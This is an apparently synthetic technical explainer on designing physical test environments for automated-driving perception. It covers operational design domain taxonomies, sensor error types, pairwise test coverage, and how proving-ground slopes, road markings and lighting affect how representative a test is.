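# Building real-world test environments that match the operational design domain of automated driving perception

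## What an operational design domain is and what a perception test consists of

An operational design domain (ODD) is the conditions in which the makers of an automated driving system intend it to work: the kinds of road, the weather, the light, the traffic, the place and the speed. Within the ODD, the vehicle depends on its perception system, which consists of the sensors and the software that turns their signals into a description of the surroundings. Before release, developers test the perception system on closed tracks, in halls with artificial fog or rain, and on public roads. Each is a test environment, a physical place whose equipment and conditions stand in for the ODD. The more closely the test environment matches the ODD, the better the test results predict how the system will perform in later driving.

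### The operational design domain

The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from *J3016* (2021), in which SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers, sorts driving automation into six levels, from none at Level 0 to full automation at Level 5. *J3016* defines an ODD as the operating conditions for which engineers specifically designed a driving system. These can include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and traffic or roadway features that must be present or absent. One example is a vehicle that operates only within a particular military base, only in daylight, and at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h).

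Under this description, night driving and motorway speeds fall outside the ODD, so nobody needs to test them. Daytime fog falls inside it because the description doesn't exclude fog. Several published taxonomies help developers specify an ODD attribute by attribute, which makes such omissions visible.

The boundary of an ODD can be blurred. SAE International also describes a highway system whose ODD requires clearly visible lane lines. If the paint is worn over a short stretch, the system continues using a digital map or the vehicle ahead. If the lines stay obscured for longer, it asks the human user to take over. The perception system therefore has to recognise the state of the road as well as the objects on it. *Automated road transport safety demonstration* (2022), from the French transport ministry's infrastructure directorate (DGITM), requires that the system can measure and observe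 the attributes of its ODD, or that something outside the vehicle can monitor them on its behalf.

### How a vehicle perceives, and how it errs

Most automated vehicles carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measure different things. A camera records how much light of each colour arrives from each direction. It captures fine detail, such as the text on a sign, but does not measure distance. The software has to infer distance from an object's apparent size, its position in the image or a comparison of images from two cameras.

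Radar emits radio waves, commonly at about 77 GHz, and receives their echoes. The delay of an echo gives the distance to the object, and the shift in its frequency gives the speed at which the object approaches or recedes. At 77 GHz, an object approaching at 10 metres per second shifts the frequency by about 5 kHz. Fog barely weakens these waves, but radar resolves direction coarsely, and a person returns a much fainter echo than a car.

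Lidar measures distance directly by emitting pulses of infrared laser light and timing their return. Thousands of pulses sent in different directions produce a three-dimensional cloud of points with more detail than radar provides. Fog and spray scatter the pulses much as they scatter visible light. Cameras, radar and lidar respond to different physical properties, so a copy of a road scene that is good enough for one can be wrong for another. For example, a dummy pedestrian may look realistic on camera but not reflect radar as a person would.

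The software then reduces these signals to a list of objects. Commonly, neural networks trained on labelled examples first pick out likely objects in each image or point cloud. Next, the software matches detections from different sensors that belong to the same object. A tracking algorithm follows each object over time and estimates its velocity. The resulting list gives each object's class, position, size and speed, which the planning software uses to plan the vehicle's motion. Some newer "end-to-end" systems turn images into steering commands with a single neural network, and may produce no object list for a tester to inspect.

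The main survey of how to test this output is by Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*. They sort what can go wrong into three kinds:

- Existence: the list omits a pedestrian who is there (a false negative), or contains one who is not (a false positive, or ghost).
- Classification: the list contains the pedestrian but labels the person a cyclist.
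- State: the object is real and correctly labelled, but its position or speed is wrong.

### The four parts of a perception test

Hoss and colleagues adopt a scheme from Stellet and colleagues that divides a test into four parts. The criterion is the statement about the system that the test should confirm or refute. The metric expresses that statement in numbers. The scenario is the conditions under which the test runs. The reference is knowledge of the ideal result, which the tester compares with the system's output.

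For example, the vehicle on the military base covers 11.2 metres per second at 25 mph. If it can brake at 4 m/s² on a wet road, braking takes 11.2² / (2 × 4), or about 15.7 metres, and a half-second delay adds another 5.6. The vehicle therefore needs about 21 metres to stop, so its developer might set the criterion that the system must report a pedestrian in its path from at least 30 metres away. The metric is the distance at which the pedestrian first appears in the object list and stays there. The scenario is a pedestrian stepping onto the road in daytime fog of a stated density while the vehicle approaches at 25 mph. The reference could come from satellite receivers on both the vehicle and the pedestrian, which use correction signals to fix a position to within a few centimetres.

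Scoring the result requires a judgement about how far apart two entries can be and still count as the same object. A program uses this limit to pair objects in the system's list with objects in the reference data. The benchmark built on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, uses a limit of 2 metres. Suppose a pedestrian stands at 30 metres. If the system reports a person at 31.5 metres, the program counts a correct detection with a position error of 1.5 metres. If the system reports the person at 32.5 metres, the program counts two existence errors, a missed pedestrian and a ghost. The number of misses in a test report therefore depends partly on the chosen limit.

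Common metrics also average over all objects without accounting for danger, so a false detection behind a hedge counts as much as one directly ahead that could trigger emergency braking. Researchers are still developing metrics that weight errors by their consequences. *EPSM* (2025), for example, tests a safety metric on 159 scenarios that each contain a collision between two vehicles, using sensor models designed to produce detection errors.

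Reference data, which many engineers call "ground truth", are independent measurements of what was really present. Hoss and colleagues distinguish the two terms because reference data come from a measuring system and can only approximate the truth. They must be more accurate than the system under test. A common and cheap method is to have people label the objects in the vehicle's own recordings, but this can miss objects in bad weather. If fog hid a pedestrian from every sensor on the vehicle, the labellers will probably not find the pedestrian either, and the test will not count the pedestrian as missed.

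The review concentrates on tests in which engineers record raw sensor signals once and later run successive software versions on the recording. This saves a great deal of driving, but it also fixes the sensors, their mounting positions and the physical conditions, so a flaw in the artificial fog affects the results of every later software version. As of 2021, Hoss and colleagues found no common methodology for real-world perception tests, and the safety standards they examined left most of the practical details to manufacturers. Part of the difficulty is that nobody can write down a complete rule for what a pedestrian looks like. Developers specify the concept through training examples instead, so a tester has no full specification to check against.

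### Why simulation does not replace physical tests

Planning software takes a list of objects as input, and a computer can generate any number of such lists. Perception starts one step earlier, with light and radio waves reflected off wet asphalt, clothing and metal. Hoss and colleagues consider real-world tests pivotal because sensor hardware interacts with its surroundings in ways that are hard to model, even in dry weather. At the time of their review, researchers were still studying how radar reflects off motorway guardrails.

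*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) gives some idea of where simulation loses accuracy. It tested a model car on indoor tracks and past obstacles in four ways: wholly in simulation, as a real car with simulated sensor signals, as a real car with virtual obstacles blended into its real sensor signals, and wholly in reality. Differences in sensor signals changed the car's behaviour more than differences in how it steered and accelerated. The tracks measured only a few metres across, the depth sensor reached 5 metres, and there was no weather, so the sizes of the effects are a poor guide to how a full-size vehicle would behave in rain. The ranking is still informative because it appeared in well-lit rooms, where sensor signals should be comparatively easy to simulate.

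*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) describes two ways a simulation can mislead. It gives false confidence when it is more benign than reality and fails to expose a real fault, and it gives false alarms when it produces failures that never occur on the road. Of the 235 studies the paper mapped on the gap between simulation and reality, only 61 combined more than one kind of measurement, such as sensor signals together with driving behaviour or safety outcomes. There is therefore little evidence that a better-looking simulation makes test results more trustworthy.

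In practice developers combine simulation with physical tests. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports 9,726 scenarios in one set of experiments and 1,056 in another, along with a limited number of runs with a physical vehicle. The physical runs supplied data for calibrating the simulation, and perception degraded in them as the researchers had expected from the simulated results. These runs help check the direction of an effect, but a few runs cannot confirm its size across thousands of scenarios. Regulators now ask for such checks too. Under regulations that UN News (2026) reported in June, manufacturers must ensure that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet credibility criteria.

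### From simulation to the public road

Test environments range roughly from full control to full realism. *WP3 State of the Art and Inventory of the Existing Situation*, a report by Régnier, Kalouguine and colleagues for the French research project PRISSMA, describes most of the types in this range.

In simulation, the tester sets every condition and can repeat a dangerous scene thousands of times without risk. On a sensor bench, a real sensor receives artificial stimuli. For example, a camera may face a screen, or a radar may face a device that returns delayed echoes. Larger benches hold a whole vehicle in place while the equipment around it imitates a drive.

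A weather chamber puts real fog or falling water between a real sensor and a real object. Régnier and colleagues list such facilities in Clermont-Ferrand in France, Ingolstadt in Germany and Tsukuba in Japan, among other places. The operator can choose the fog's density, but the length of the building limits how far away an object can be and how fast a vehicle can drive.

A proving ground, or test track, is a closed site with roads for vehicle tests. The complete vehicle drives at normal speed on real asphalt, and dummies replace people so that a failure injures nobody. Régnier and colleagues rate test tracks as highly representative but expensive and limited in variety, since every new scenario costs money to set up and some weather and lighting conditions are hard to recreate.

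Public road tests involve real traffic and weather, but the tester controls neither. A team may wait months for dense fog, cannot ask a child to run into the street, and exposes other road users to the failures it is looking for. Road tests can also show that a manufacturer has not merely tuned its system to a known set of scenarios, as The BRAKE Report's *New Assessment and Testing Methodology for Vehicle Type Approval* points out, and no staged test can match them in this.

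This ranking of test environments by their resemblance to real roads holds only on average. A fog chamber reproduces the air on a foggy road far better than a proving ground does on a clear day, but its floor and walls resemble a road much less. A developer who wants to test several attributes of an ODD will usually need several environments, and will have to infer from the separate results how perception would perform under combinations of conditions that no single environment produced.

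### Repeatability and representativeness

A test environment's repeatability is easy to confuse with its representativeness. Repeatability is how closely the conditions match when the tester runs the same test again. Representativeness is how closely the test conditions, and the system's responses to them, match those in the ODD. The definition includes responses because a copy need not be exact in every respect. For example, a dummy without a face can be representative for radar if its echo resembles a person's.

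A test can be repeatable and still unrepresentative. Suppose the developer of the military-base vehicle builds a fog machine on a proving ground. The machine fills the last 10 metres in front of a dummy with fog that removes 3% of the light per metre, and instruments measure the same density in each of ten runs. In every run, the system reports the dummy from about 40 metres away, varying by less than a metre, and so passes its 30-metre criterion.

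Natural fog on the base would fill the whole distance between the vehicle and the pedestrian. At 30 metres, a lidar pulse in the test crosses 10 metres of fog each way, and 0.97²⁰, or 54%, of the light remains. In natural fog of the same density, the pulse crosses 60 metres of fog in total, and 0.97⁶⁰, or 16%, remains. The test fog has the right density but covers too little of the distance. Ten more runs would narrow the scatter of the result but would not reduce this error.

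The developer could still use the machine to check whether a software update had changed anything, since both versions would run in the same conditions. However, the version that does better in 10 metres of fog might do worse in 30. Natural fog on the base is within the ODD, but it may thin out before the second run, so a change in the result could come from the software or the weather.

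## Turning the operating conditions into a list of tests

An ODD description is usually too general to test directly. "Daylight on a military base", for example, does not specify how hard it may rain, how low the sun may be or what may stand beside the road. To derive tests, a developer lists the ODD's attributes, gives each a measurable quantity and a range, and finds out which affect the sensors. The developer then chooses combinations of values and assigns each combination to a test environment that can produce it.

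### Listing the attributes

Developers can use a published taxonomy as a checklist. The international one is ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), better known by its number, ISO 34503. It sorts attributes into three groups:

- Scenery elements have a fixed location, such as roads, junctions and signs.
- Environmental conditions cover weather, airborne particles, light and data connections.
- Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself, including its speed.

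Each group branches into finer attributes. Scenery, for example, leads to the drivable area, then to the lane, then to the lane marking.

ISO 34503 grew out of PAS 1883, a British specification that BSI published as *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020). BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025) introduces the current PAS 1883, which is a guide to applying the ISO standard. *OpenODD* (2025), from ASAM, an association that standardises data formats for vehicle development, adds a machine-readable way to write an ODD, so a program can check whether a planned test lies inside it.

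Developers need a convention for attributes that a description leaves out. Under the permissive assumption in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024), an ODD that does not mention road type allows every road type. This is why the military-base vehicle's ODD includes daytime fog. Under the opposite convention, the ODD would exclude everything unlisted, and the developer would not need to test in fog. Under ISO 34503, listing an attribute includes all of its subattributes, so an ODD that lists "rain" without further detail also includes cloudbursts.

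No taxonomy is exhaustive. A concept paper by ASAM therefore defines a description as complete if it places every attribute of the chosen taxonomy inside or outside the boundary. A complete description can still omit something that the taxonomy lacks. Checklists also record dependencies between attributes poorly. BSI's example is a system that may use motorways only when it is not raining. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues for ontologies, which record logical relationships between entities as well as their categories.

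Taxonomies differ most on what may block or crowd a sensor's view. DGITM found that published approaches agree on road geometry but not on whether an ODD should include visibility, traffic density or fixed obstructions. It proposes leaving hazards out of the ODD and describing them in driving scenarios instead, partly because drivers can't be expected to know a detailed list of hazards the system can handle, and partly because such a list would reveal detection abilities that manufacturers prefer to keep secret. A developer who follows this advice needs a source other than the ODD for the pedestrians, parked vans and signposts to include in the tests.

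### Giving each attribute a quantity and a range

ISO 34503 requires an objective measurement for every attribute. For rain, BSI uses millimetres per hour and suggests five classes: light (below 2.5), moderate (2.5 to 7.6), heavy (7.6 to 50), violent (50 to 100) and cloudburst (above 100). The developer must also state the period and area over which the rate is averaged, because rain can change within seconds and over tens of metres.

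These rainfall classes are wide. Rain at 8 mm/h and rain at 49 mm/h both count as "heavy", although the second delivers about six times as much water, so a single test at 8 mm/h is weak evidence of performance across the class. The classes also don't account for drop size distribution, which BSI acknowledges may change the effect on the vehicle.

BSI's light levels have the same problem. BSI defines day as more than 2,000 lux and night as less than 1 lux, and classes everything between as low ambient light. A street lit to 10 lux at midnight is therefore in the same class as a dark, overcast afternoon at 1,000 lux.

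BSI recommends describing fog by its meteorological optical range (MOR), the distance over which the air removes 95% of a beam of light. The fog in the military-base example, which removed 3% of the light per metre, has an MOR of about 98 metres. BSI cautions that visibility applies directly only to sensors that use visible light, so this figure is not enough to determine how the same fog affects lidar or radar.

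Other attributes have no instrument reading. BSI grades snowfall by how far a person can see, with heavy snow starting below 500 metres, but acknowledges that the build-up of snow on surfaces may matter more than the rate at which it falls. ISO 34503 lists lane markings as "clear", "blurred", "temporary" or none, but sets no threshold between clear and blurred, so the developer has to supply one, such as the share of headlight light that the paint reflects back. The scope of BSI's newer guide, *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, addresses some of the gaps by including how to describe rain and wind that vary in space and time, and extra attributes for vulnerable road users.

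Once an attribute has a range, its limits need tests as well. ISO 34503 recommends testing inside the ODD, across its boundary and outside it. If the limit for rain is 7.6 mm/h, the developer might test at 7 and 9 mm/h, and check that the system does not start at 20 mm/h.

### Finding which attributes affect the sensors

A full ODD description can have hundreds of attributes, many of which make no difference to perception. *A Systematic Methodology for Specifying the Operational Design Domain of Automated Vehicles* (Eichenseer, Sarkar and Shakeri) narrows the list by deriving a sensing requirement from the regulations and the planned manoeuvres, then examining which attributes could stop the sensors from meeting it. The earlier studies it collects link fog, rain and lighting to changes in sensor range and accuracy.

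The worked example is an automated lane-keeping system that drives at up to 130 km/h, for which UN Regulation 157 requires a forward detection range of at least 150 metres. In CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, a camera detected a vehicle at 204.8 metres by day but only 135.0 metres at night. Adding lidar raised the night range to 193.4 metres. A developer with only the camera would have to exclude night driving at that speed, while a developer with both sensors could include night driving but would then have to test it.

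These distances come from simulated sensors, so they are better for choosing which attributes to test than for deciding whether a real vehicle passes. The analysis also depends on the hardware. Eichenseer and colleagues note that cameras from two manufacturers can respond differently to sun glare, so a developer who changes cameras may need to test an attribute they had dropped.

### Taking test conditions from crash records

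Crash records can supply the roadside objects and obstructions that an ODD description leaves out. Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues used such records in *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios* to improve tests of automatic emergency braking (AEB). They first searched German and Swedish crash databases for the most important type of conflict, which was a pedestrian crossing the path of a car driving straight ahead. This type made up 52–69% of car-to-pedestrian crashes and 63–82% of the fatal ones.

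The databases rarely record what stood nearby, so the researchers examined individual crashes of this type using site photographs, insurance files, reconstructions and, for 33 of them, images from the car's camera. In 115 of the 140 cases in their table, posts stood on the side the pedestrian came from. There were usually several, ranging from signposts about 7 cm thick to streetlights about 23 cm thick. In 67 cases, something partly or wholly blocked the view, most often a vehicle moving or stopped in traffic. In about a fifth of the crashes with camera images, another pedestrian or cyclist was within 7 metres of the person hit.

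Standard tests are much barer. Some include a child who emerges from behind parked cars on the near side of the road, but Petersson and colleagues found no equivalent for vehicles on the opposite side or for pedestrians who appear between vehicles. They proposed adding a row of four bollards in front of the pedestrian's path in one standard test and a 7 cm post carrying two signs in another. ISO 34503's predecessor lists bollards as street furniture, but the entry does not specify where they stand relative to the pedestrian, which determines what they hide.

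The researchers also measured ordinary traffic at two crossings. At the Norwegian crossing, many pedestrians cut across at an angle. At the Stockholm crossing, they sped up just before stepping onto the road, unlike the dummies in typical tests.

The 140 cases show that these features occur in real crash scenes, which is enough reason to include them in a test. Because the cases are not a random sample, their proportions do not show how common each feature is in crashes generally. They also do not show that posts make crashes more likely, since posts also stand beside crossings where no crashes happen. Testing that would require comparing these crossings with similar ones without crashes, or running tests with and without the post.

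### Choosing combinations

Even a short list of attributes produces more combinations than anyone can drive. As an illustration, suppose a developer keeps five attributes:

- 4 rain classes: none, light, moderate and heavy
- 3 light levels: day, dusk and night
- 4 types of road user: adult pedestrian, child, cyclist and motorcyclist
- 5 speeds: 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 km/h
- 3 states of road marking: clear, blurred and unmarked

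This gives 4 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 3 = 720 test conditions. If one track booking allows 40 runs, testing each condition once would take 18 bookings.

A common compromise is pairwise coverage, in which every value of each attribute occurs at least once with every value of every other attribute. Each run has one speed and one rain class, and there are 5 × 4 = 20 ways to combine them, so the list needs at least 20 runs. The following list reaches that minimum, with one run per cell.

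| Speed | No rain | Light rain | Moderate rain | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | adult, day, clear | child, dusk, blurred | cyclist, night, unmarked | motorcyclist, day, clear |
| 30 km/h | child, night, clear | adult, day, unmarked | motorcyclist, day, blurred | cyclist, dusk, clear |
| 40 km/h | cyclist, day, blurred | motorcyclist, night, clear | adult, dusk, clear | child, day, unmarked |
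| 50 km/h | motorcyclist, dusk, unmarked | cyclist, day, clear | child, day, clear | adult, night, blurred |
| 60 km/h | adult, night, blurred | child, day, unmarked | cyclist, dusk, clear | motorcyclist, day, clear |

The list contains a child at night, a child in heavy rain, and heavy rain at night, but not a child in heavy rain at night. A perception system that handles any two of these conditions together but fails when all three coincide would pass every run. The five attributes have 533 possible combinations of three values, and 20 runs can contain at most 200 of them. Covering all 533 would take at least 80 runs, since rain class, road user and speed alone combine in 4 × 4 × 5 ways.

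*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes covering pairs or triples only among the attributes that influence the function under test, and adding tests at the boundaries. The boundary tests address another gap in the table, the lack of runs between its chosen values. A system might fail at 45 km/h because of how its software switches between short-range and long-range detection, and none of the 20 runs would show it.

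A coverage score can hide such gaps. *WM-Cov* (2026), which concerns simulated tests, combines the share of single values covered with the share of pairs covered, because driving failures often arise from interactions. In the example, five runs can cover every single value but at most 50 of the 143 pairs. If both shares had equal weight, the score could reach about 67%, even though the runs would cover at most 50 of the 533 combinations of three values, or about 9%.

 

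Dependencies within the ODD shorten the full list but can lengthen the pairwise one. If the vehicle had to stay at or below 40 km/h in rain, 216 of the 720 conditions would fall outside the ODD, but pairwise coverage would need at least 23 runs instead of 20. Combining the three classes of rain with the four road users takes 12 runs, all at 40 km/h or below. Combining 50 and 60 km/h with the four road users takes another 8, all in dry weather. The last 3 runs cover 20, 30 and 40 km/h in dry weather.

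With one run per condition, the developer also cannot tell what caused a failure. If the system misses the adult at 50 km/h, the cause could be the rain, the darkness, the speed or a combination. The developer can use the 20 remaining runs to change one attribute at a time. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) keeps the road scenes fixed, varies weather and light together, and maps where each detector meets a required score, but it leaves open how well a small number of tests can locate a detector's limits.

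### Dividing the ODD into micro-ODDs

Another way to keep the list manageable is to start with a very small part of the ODD and add to it. Schäfer and Cichon (2025), in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, call such a part a micro-ODD. They tried the method in simulation, without a physical vehicle, for a shunting locomotive with lidar, camera and satellite positioning in a Munich rail yard.

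One rail study fixed almost all the operating conditions, limiting the tests to one route, clear weather, and the hours between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. It then divided the route into four sections, starting a new one wherever the track layout became more complex, and set pass and fail criteria for each. For example, the locomotive had to stop for an obstacle on its own track but continue past one on a neighbouring track.

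Schäfer and Cichon represented every obstacle as a cube instead of listing rabbits, people and fallen cargo. The cube's edge length ranged from 0.5 metres, for the smallest object the system had to recognise, to 3 metres, roughly the size of a freight wagon. The sizes increased in steps of 0.5 metres, and a size of zero meant an empty track. Testing seven sizes in each of eight scenario variations gave 56 runs.

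The system detected cubes smaller than 2 metres, but detection became unstable and then failed as cube size increased, because the default settings of the software that grouped lidar points did not suit large objects. A tester who assumed that large obstacles are easy to detect might have tried only the smallest cubes. The runs also showed that the map was too coarse for curves, which made the locomotive stop for obstacles beside its track.

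Cubes suited this system because it checked only whether something was on the track, not what it was. A road vehicle would need realistic test targets as well, because a camera network trained on pictures of pedestrians could miss a cube and still recognise people, or the reverse. Schäfer and Cichon suggest that the method could extend to roads. Each new kind of weather or junction would then add another micro-ODD, and the developer would still have to decide which ones to combine.

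### Assigning each test to an environment

Fifteen of the 20 runs in the table need rain. A weather chamber can produce it, but a vehicle at 60 km/h crosses a 30-metre chamber in 1.8 seconds. A proving ground is long enough but may not have rain.

Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Methodology for Test Case Allocation based on a Formalized ODD*, automate this matching by describing tests and test environments in the same format. Their template follows ISO 34503 and adds four attributes, each with a score from 1 (low) to 3 (high):

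- how well the environment protects people during the test
- how complex a test it can stage
- how closely it reproduces real conditions
- how closely the system under test resembles the production version

A program then compares what the test requires with what the environment offers, entry by entry. Text and yes-or-no entries must match, and a required number must not exceed the available one.

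In their case study, a truck reverses to a loading dock while a fixed camera monitors the area behind it. Low sun can dazzle the camera. CARLA can place the sun at the right angle, but the researchers judged that it does not reliably reproduce the effect of glare on the camera. They therefore wrote a rule that lowers CARLA's score for the system under test from 2 to 1 when the sun is 10° or less above the horizon and within a 20° range of directions. The program rejected CARLA and accepted a physical rig with a scale-model truck.

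The result follows from the scores the researchers entered, so the program applies their judgement without testing it. But it lets an assessor see the rule and dispute it. The program also compares numbers crudely, as Skoglund and colleagues acknowledge for quantities such as temperature that have limits at both ends. It would match a test at −10 °C to a track with a maximum of 35 °C, even if the track never froze.

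Once a test has an environment, the developer can specify the test in full. ISO 34505, *Road vehicles* (2025), defines a test case as the inputs, steps, test platform and expected results for a particular objective. For proving grounds, ASAM's *A Blueprint for New ADAS/AD Test Strategies* adds each participant's path, the equipment (including driving robots and weather stations) and the data connections between them.

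The specification for the 50 km/h run in heavy rain might require an adult dummy crossing from the right at 5 km/h, rain averaging 20 mm/h over one minute, and less than 1 lux of ambient light. With the braking and delay assumed for the military-base vehicle, stopping from 50 km/h takes about 31 metres, so the pass criterion might be detection from at least 40 metres.

ISO 34505 also provides for comparing the specified test with the one actually run. If the rain gauge recorded only 5 mm/h, the run belongs in the moderate class. Since no other run in the table combines heavy rain with night, the developer would have to repeat the run to restore pairwise coverage.

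## Reproducing the road, its markings and its lighting

A specification such as "adult crossing at 5 km/h, less than 1 lux" leaves much of the scene undefined, including the slope of the road, the age of its paint, the objects beside it and the direction of the light. Test engineers have to create each of these on a proving ground. Many of the rules they follow are meant to make tests repeatable, and some do this by removing features found on ordinary roads.

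### Generic tracks, town replicas and copies of one site

In *Approval Procedure for Controlled Environment Test Equipment*, a second report from the PRISSMA project, Regnier, Boudali and colleagues found no standard that defines the features of a proving ground for automated driving. When a test follows a regulation or protocol, the requirements come from that document. For other tests, the operator can design the track freely and should document it.

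A generic track has long, wide surfaces on which testers can lay out many scenes. Bosch's track at Juvincourt in France is 1.8 km long and 50 metres wide. Régnier and colleagues, in an inventory of French sites, consider it useful for recreating some interactions on fast roads. It has room for about 14 lanes side by side, but a vehicle at 130 km/h reaches the end in 50 seconds. Testers also have to supply any barriers, gantries and signs that the intended motorway has.

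A town replica has streets and junctions already in place. The company Transpolis has run a full-scale model of a city at Fromenteaux in eastern France since 2018, and a second site nearby that imitates an empty rural area. Fixed structures affect perception because they hide pedestrians until the vehicle reaches a corner, cast shadows and reflect radar waves.

The largest sites combine both approaches. Vanek (2026), in *Waymo buys Phoenix-area testing grounds*, reports that the robotaxi company Waymo paid $220 million for nearly 5,500 acres (22 km²) of former Chrysler proving grounds in Arizona. According to Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, the site has simulated city streets, a four-mile oval, a freeway area and a course for testing vehicle dynamics. Waymo plans to use it for driverless tests, motion-control checks and staff training. The roads cover many layouts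 but share Arizona's climate, so a developer preparing for a rainy city would need other equipment or another site.

Copying the deployment site makes sense when the ODD is a single place. Régnier and colleagues classify tracks that represent the final site as a separate type, suited to city shuttles and farm vehicles. The Pavin site at Cézeaux is a related example, although it reproduces low-speed urban driving at 30 km/h in general rather than a particular street. It also exists as a digital model for simulation.

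For the military-base vehicle, the developer could go further and copy the base's own gatehouse, fences and crossings. A pass on this copy would be good evidence that the vehicle can handle that base, but only weak evidence that it can handle another. The copy would also go out of date whenever the base repainted its roads or let a hedge grow. If the developer can close part of the base to other traffic, it can test there instead of building a copy.

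### Slope and surface

Regulations usually specify a test track's geometry, surface condition and grip. Regnier and colleagues compared these requirements and found that Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, and UN Regulation 152, which covers automatic emergency braking, both limited the slope to 1% lengthwise and sideways. Both also required a dry surface. Real roads usually slope sideways to drain rainwater, by an amount that depends on the curve and the speed of traffic, so Regnier and colleagues concluded that a compliant track does not represent a normal road.

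Euro NCAP has since relaxed this rule. Its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) keeps the 1% limit lengthwise but allows up to 3% sideways. Its guidance on lighting gives about 2.5% as the typical slope of roads and test surfaces, so a road sloped for ordinary drainage can now comply. A flat track still complies, and the protocol does not require tests on both.

The sideways slope matters most on a road that falls away on both sides of the centre line. With a slope of 2.5% each way, the far edge of a 3.5-metre opposite lane is 17.5 cm lower than it would be if the vehicle's own lane continued as a flat plane. Lidar software often has to separate objects from the ground. Software that does this by fitting a single plane to the vehicle's own lane could discard the lowest 17.5 cm of an object at that edge, and so might miss a small piece of debris entirely.

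A constant slope along the road has little effect because the vehicle and the object tilt together, but a change of slope between them can cause a large error in a camera's estimate of distance. A single camera can estimate distance by measuring how far below the horizon an object touches the road. For a camera 1.4 metres above a flat road, the feet of a pedestrian 50 metres away appear 1.4/50 = 0.028 radians below the horizon.

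If the road instead begins to climb at 1% just in front of the vehicle, the pedestrian stands half a metre higher and the angle shrinks to 0.9/50 = 0.018 radians. Software that assumes a flat road would calculate a distance of 1.4/0.018, or about 78 metres. Real systems can combine several cues and should do better, but a track with one constant slope would never expose the error.

Euro NCAP's surface rules bar large dips, cracks, manhole covers and reflective studs within 5 metres to either side of the test path, because they may cause abnormal sensor readings. On a public road, radar software must distinguish the echo of a metal manhole cover from that of a stopped car, and a test on the cleared surface cannot show whether it does so.

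Grip affects whether a vehicle can still stop in time after a late detection. The protocol requires a peak braking coefficient of at least 0.9, which laboratories measure with a reference tyre at 64.4 km/h on a dry surface. At that value, tyres can slow a vehicle at about 8.8 m/s², so braking from 50 km/h to a stop takes about 11 metres. At the 4 m/s² assumed for the military-base vehicle on a wet road, it takes about 24 metres. A perception system could therefore detect a pedestrian 13 metres too late for the wet road and still let the vehicle stop in time on the track. Recording the detection distance, as well as whether the vehicle stopped, would show when this happens.

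### Signs and markings

Signs differ between countries, even within the European Union, so a track built for one country can be wrong for another. France's official instruction on road signs and markings, which dates from 1963, has nine parts, including separate ones for hazards, junctions and temporary signs. Regnier and colleagues recommend that proving grounds provide signs suited to each test's purpose, and suggest keeping some in different states of wear.

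The French standard for road paint sets minimum values for markings in millicandelas per square metre per lux (mcd/m²/lx), a unit that expresses how bright the paint looks for each lux of light that reaches it.

| Condition | Type of marking | Minimum (mcd/m²/lx) |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight | White, retroreflective | 100 |
| Daylight | White, not retroreflective | 130 |
| Daylight | Yellow | 80 |
| Night, dry | Permanent | 150 |
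| Night, dry | Temporary | 200 |
| Night, wet or raining | Markings rated for wet conditions | 35 |

The daylight figures measure how paint scatters light from the whole sky. A value of 100 means that the paint looks about a third as bright as a perfectly white matt surface, which would reach about 318. The night figures measure retroreflection, in which small glass beads in the paint send headlight beams back towards the vehicle. On a wet road, a film of water covers the beads and reflects much of the light away, so the wet minimum for permanent markings is less than a quarter of the dry one.

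These differences produce a wide range of brightness. Under 2,000 lux of daylight, white retroreflective paint at its minimum has a luminance of 200 candelas per square metre. Under 10 lux from headlights at night, the same line has a luminance of 1.5 candelas per square metre when dry and 0.35 when wet. A camera detects the contrast between the line and the road around it, so the same paint stands out more on fresh black asphalt than on pale concrete. When Regnier and colleagues compared Euro NCAP and UN Regulation 152, neither specified the colour of the road surface.

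The figures are also a poor guide to how well lidar detects a line. They describe visible light reflected to a viewpoint some distance from the headlights, whereas lidar uses infrared and its receiver sits next to its emitter. A developer who relies on lidar to find lane markings would have to measure their infrared reflectivity separately.

Worn markings are harder to reproduce than new ones. French paint certificates cover between 50,000 and 2 million wheel passes, but few vehicles use a test track. If a track hosted 40 runs a day and both axles crossed the line every time, the line would take 625 days to receive 50,000 passes and 68 years to receive 2 million. Sun and rain would age the paint in the meantime, so it might fade evenly, without the patches that tyres leave on a busy road.

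A proving ground can instead grind away part of a line or paint over it, but Regnier and colleagues found no official measure of wear to aim for. For example, two lines that originally returned 150 mcd/m²/lx at night could both now average 75, one because half its paint has worn off in patches while the rest is as bright as before, and the other because the whole line has faded. The camera would see bright fragments in the first case and a faint continuous stripe in the second. Software that handles one could fail on the other, and a report that called both lines "50% worn" would hide the difference.

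Developers face the same gap when they try to apply ISO 34503's categories of "clear" and "blurred". Until there is an agreed measure, a tester can at least record the brightness of the remaining paint, the share of the line that is missing and the colour of the road surface, and photograph the line. Testers at another track could then try to reproduce it. Regnier and colleagues add that the effect of wear on vehicle sensors is still undefined, so nobody can yet say which of these measurements best predicts detection.

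### Roadside clutter

Barriers, bollards, posts and traffic lights are common on roads, but Regnier and colleagues note that official protocols do not require proving grounds to have them. They recommend installing components certified to national or international standards, so that vehicles encounter the same items as on real roads.

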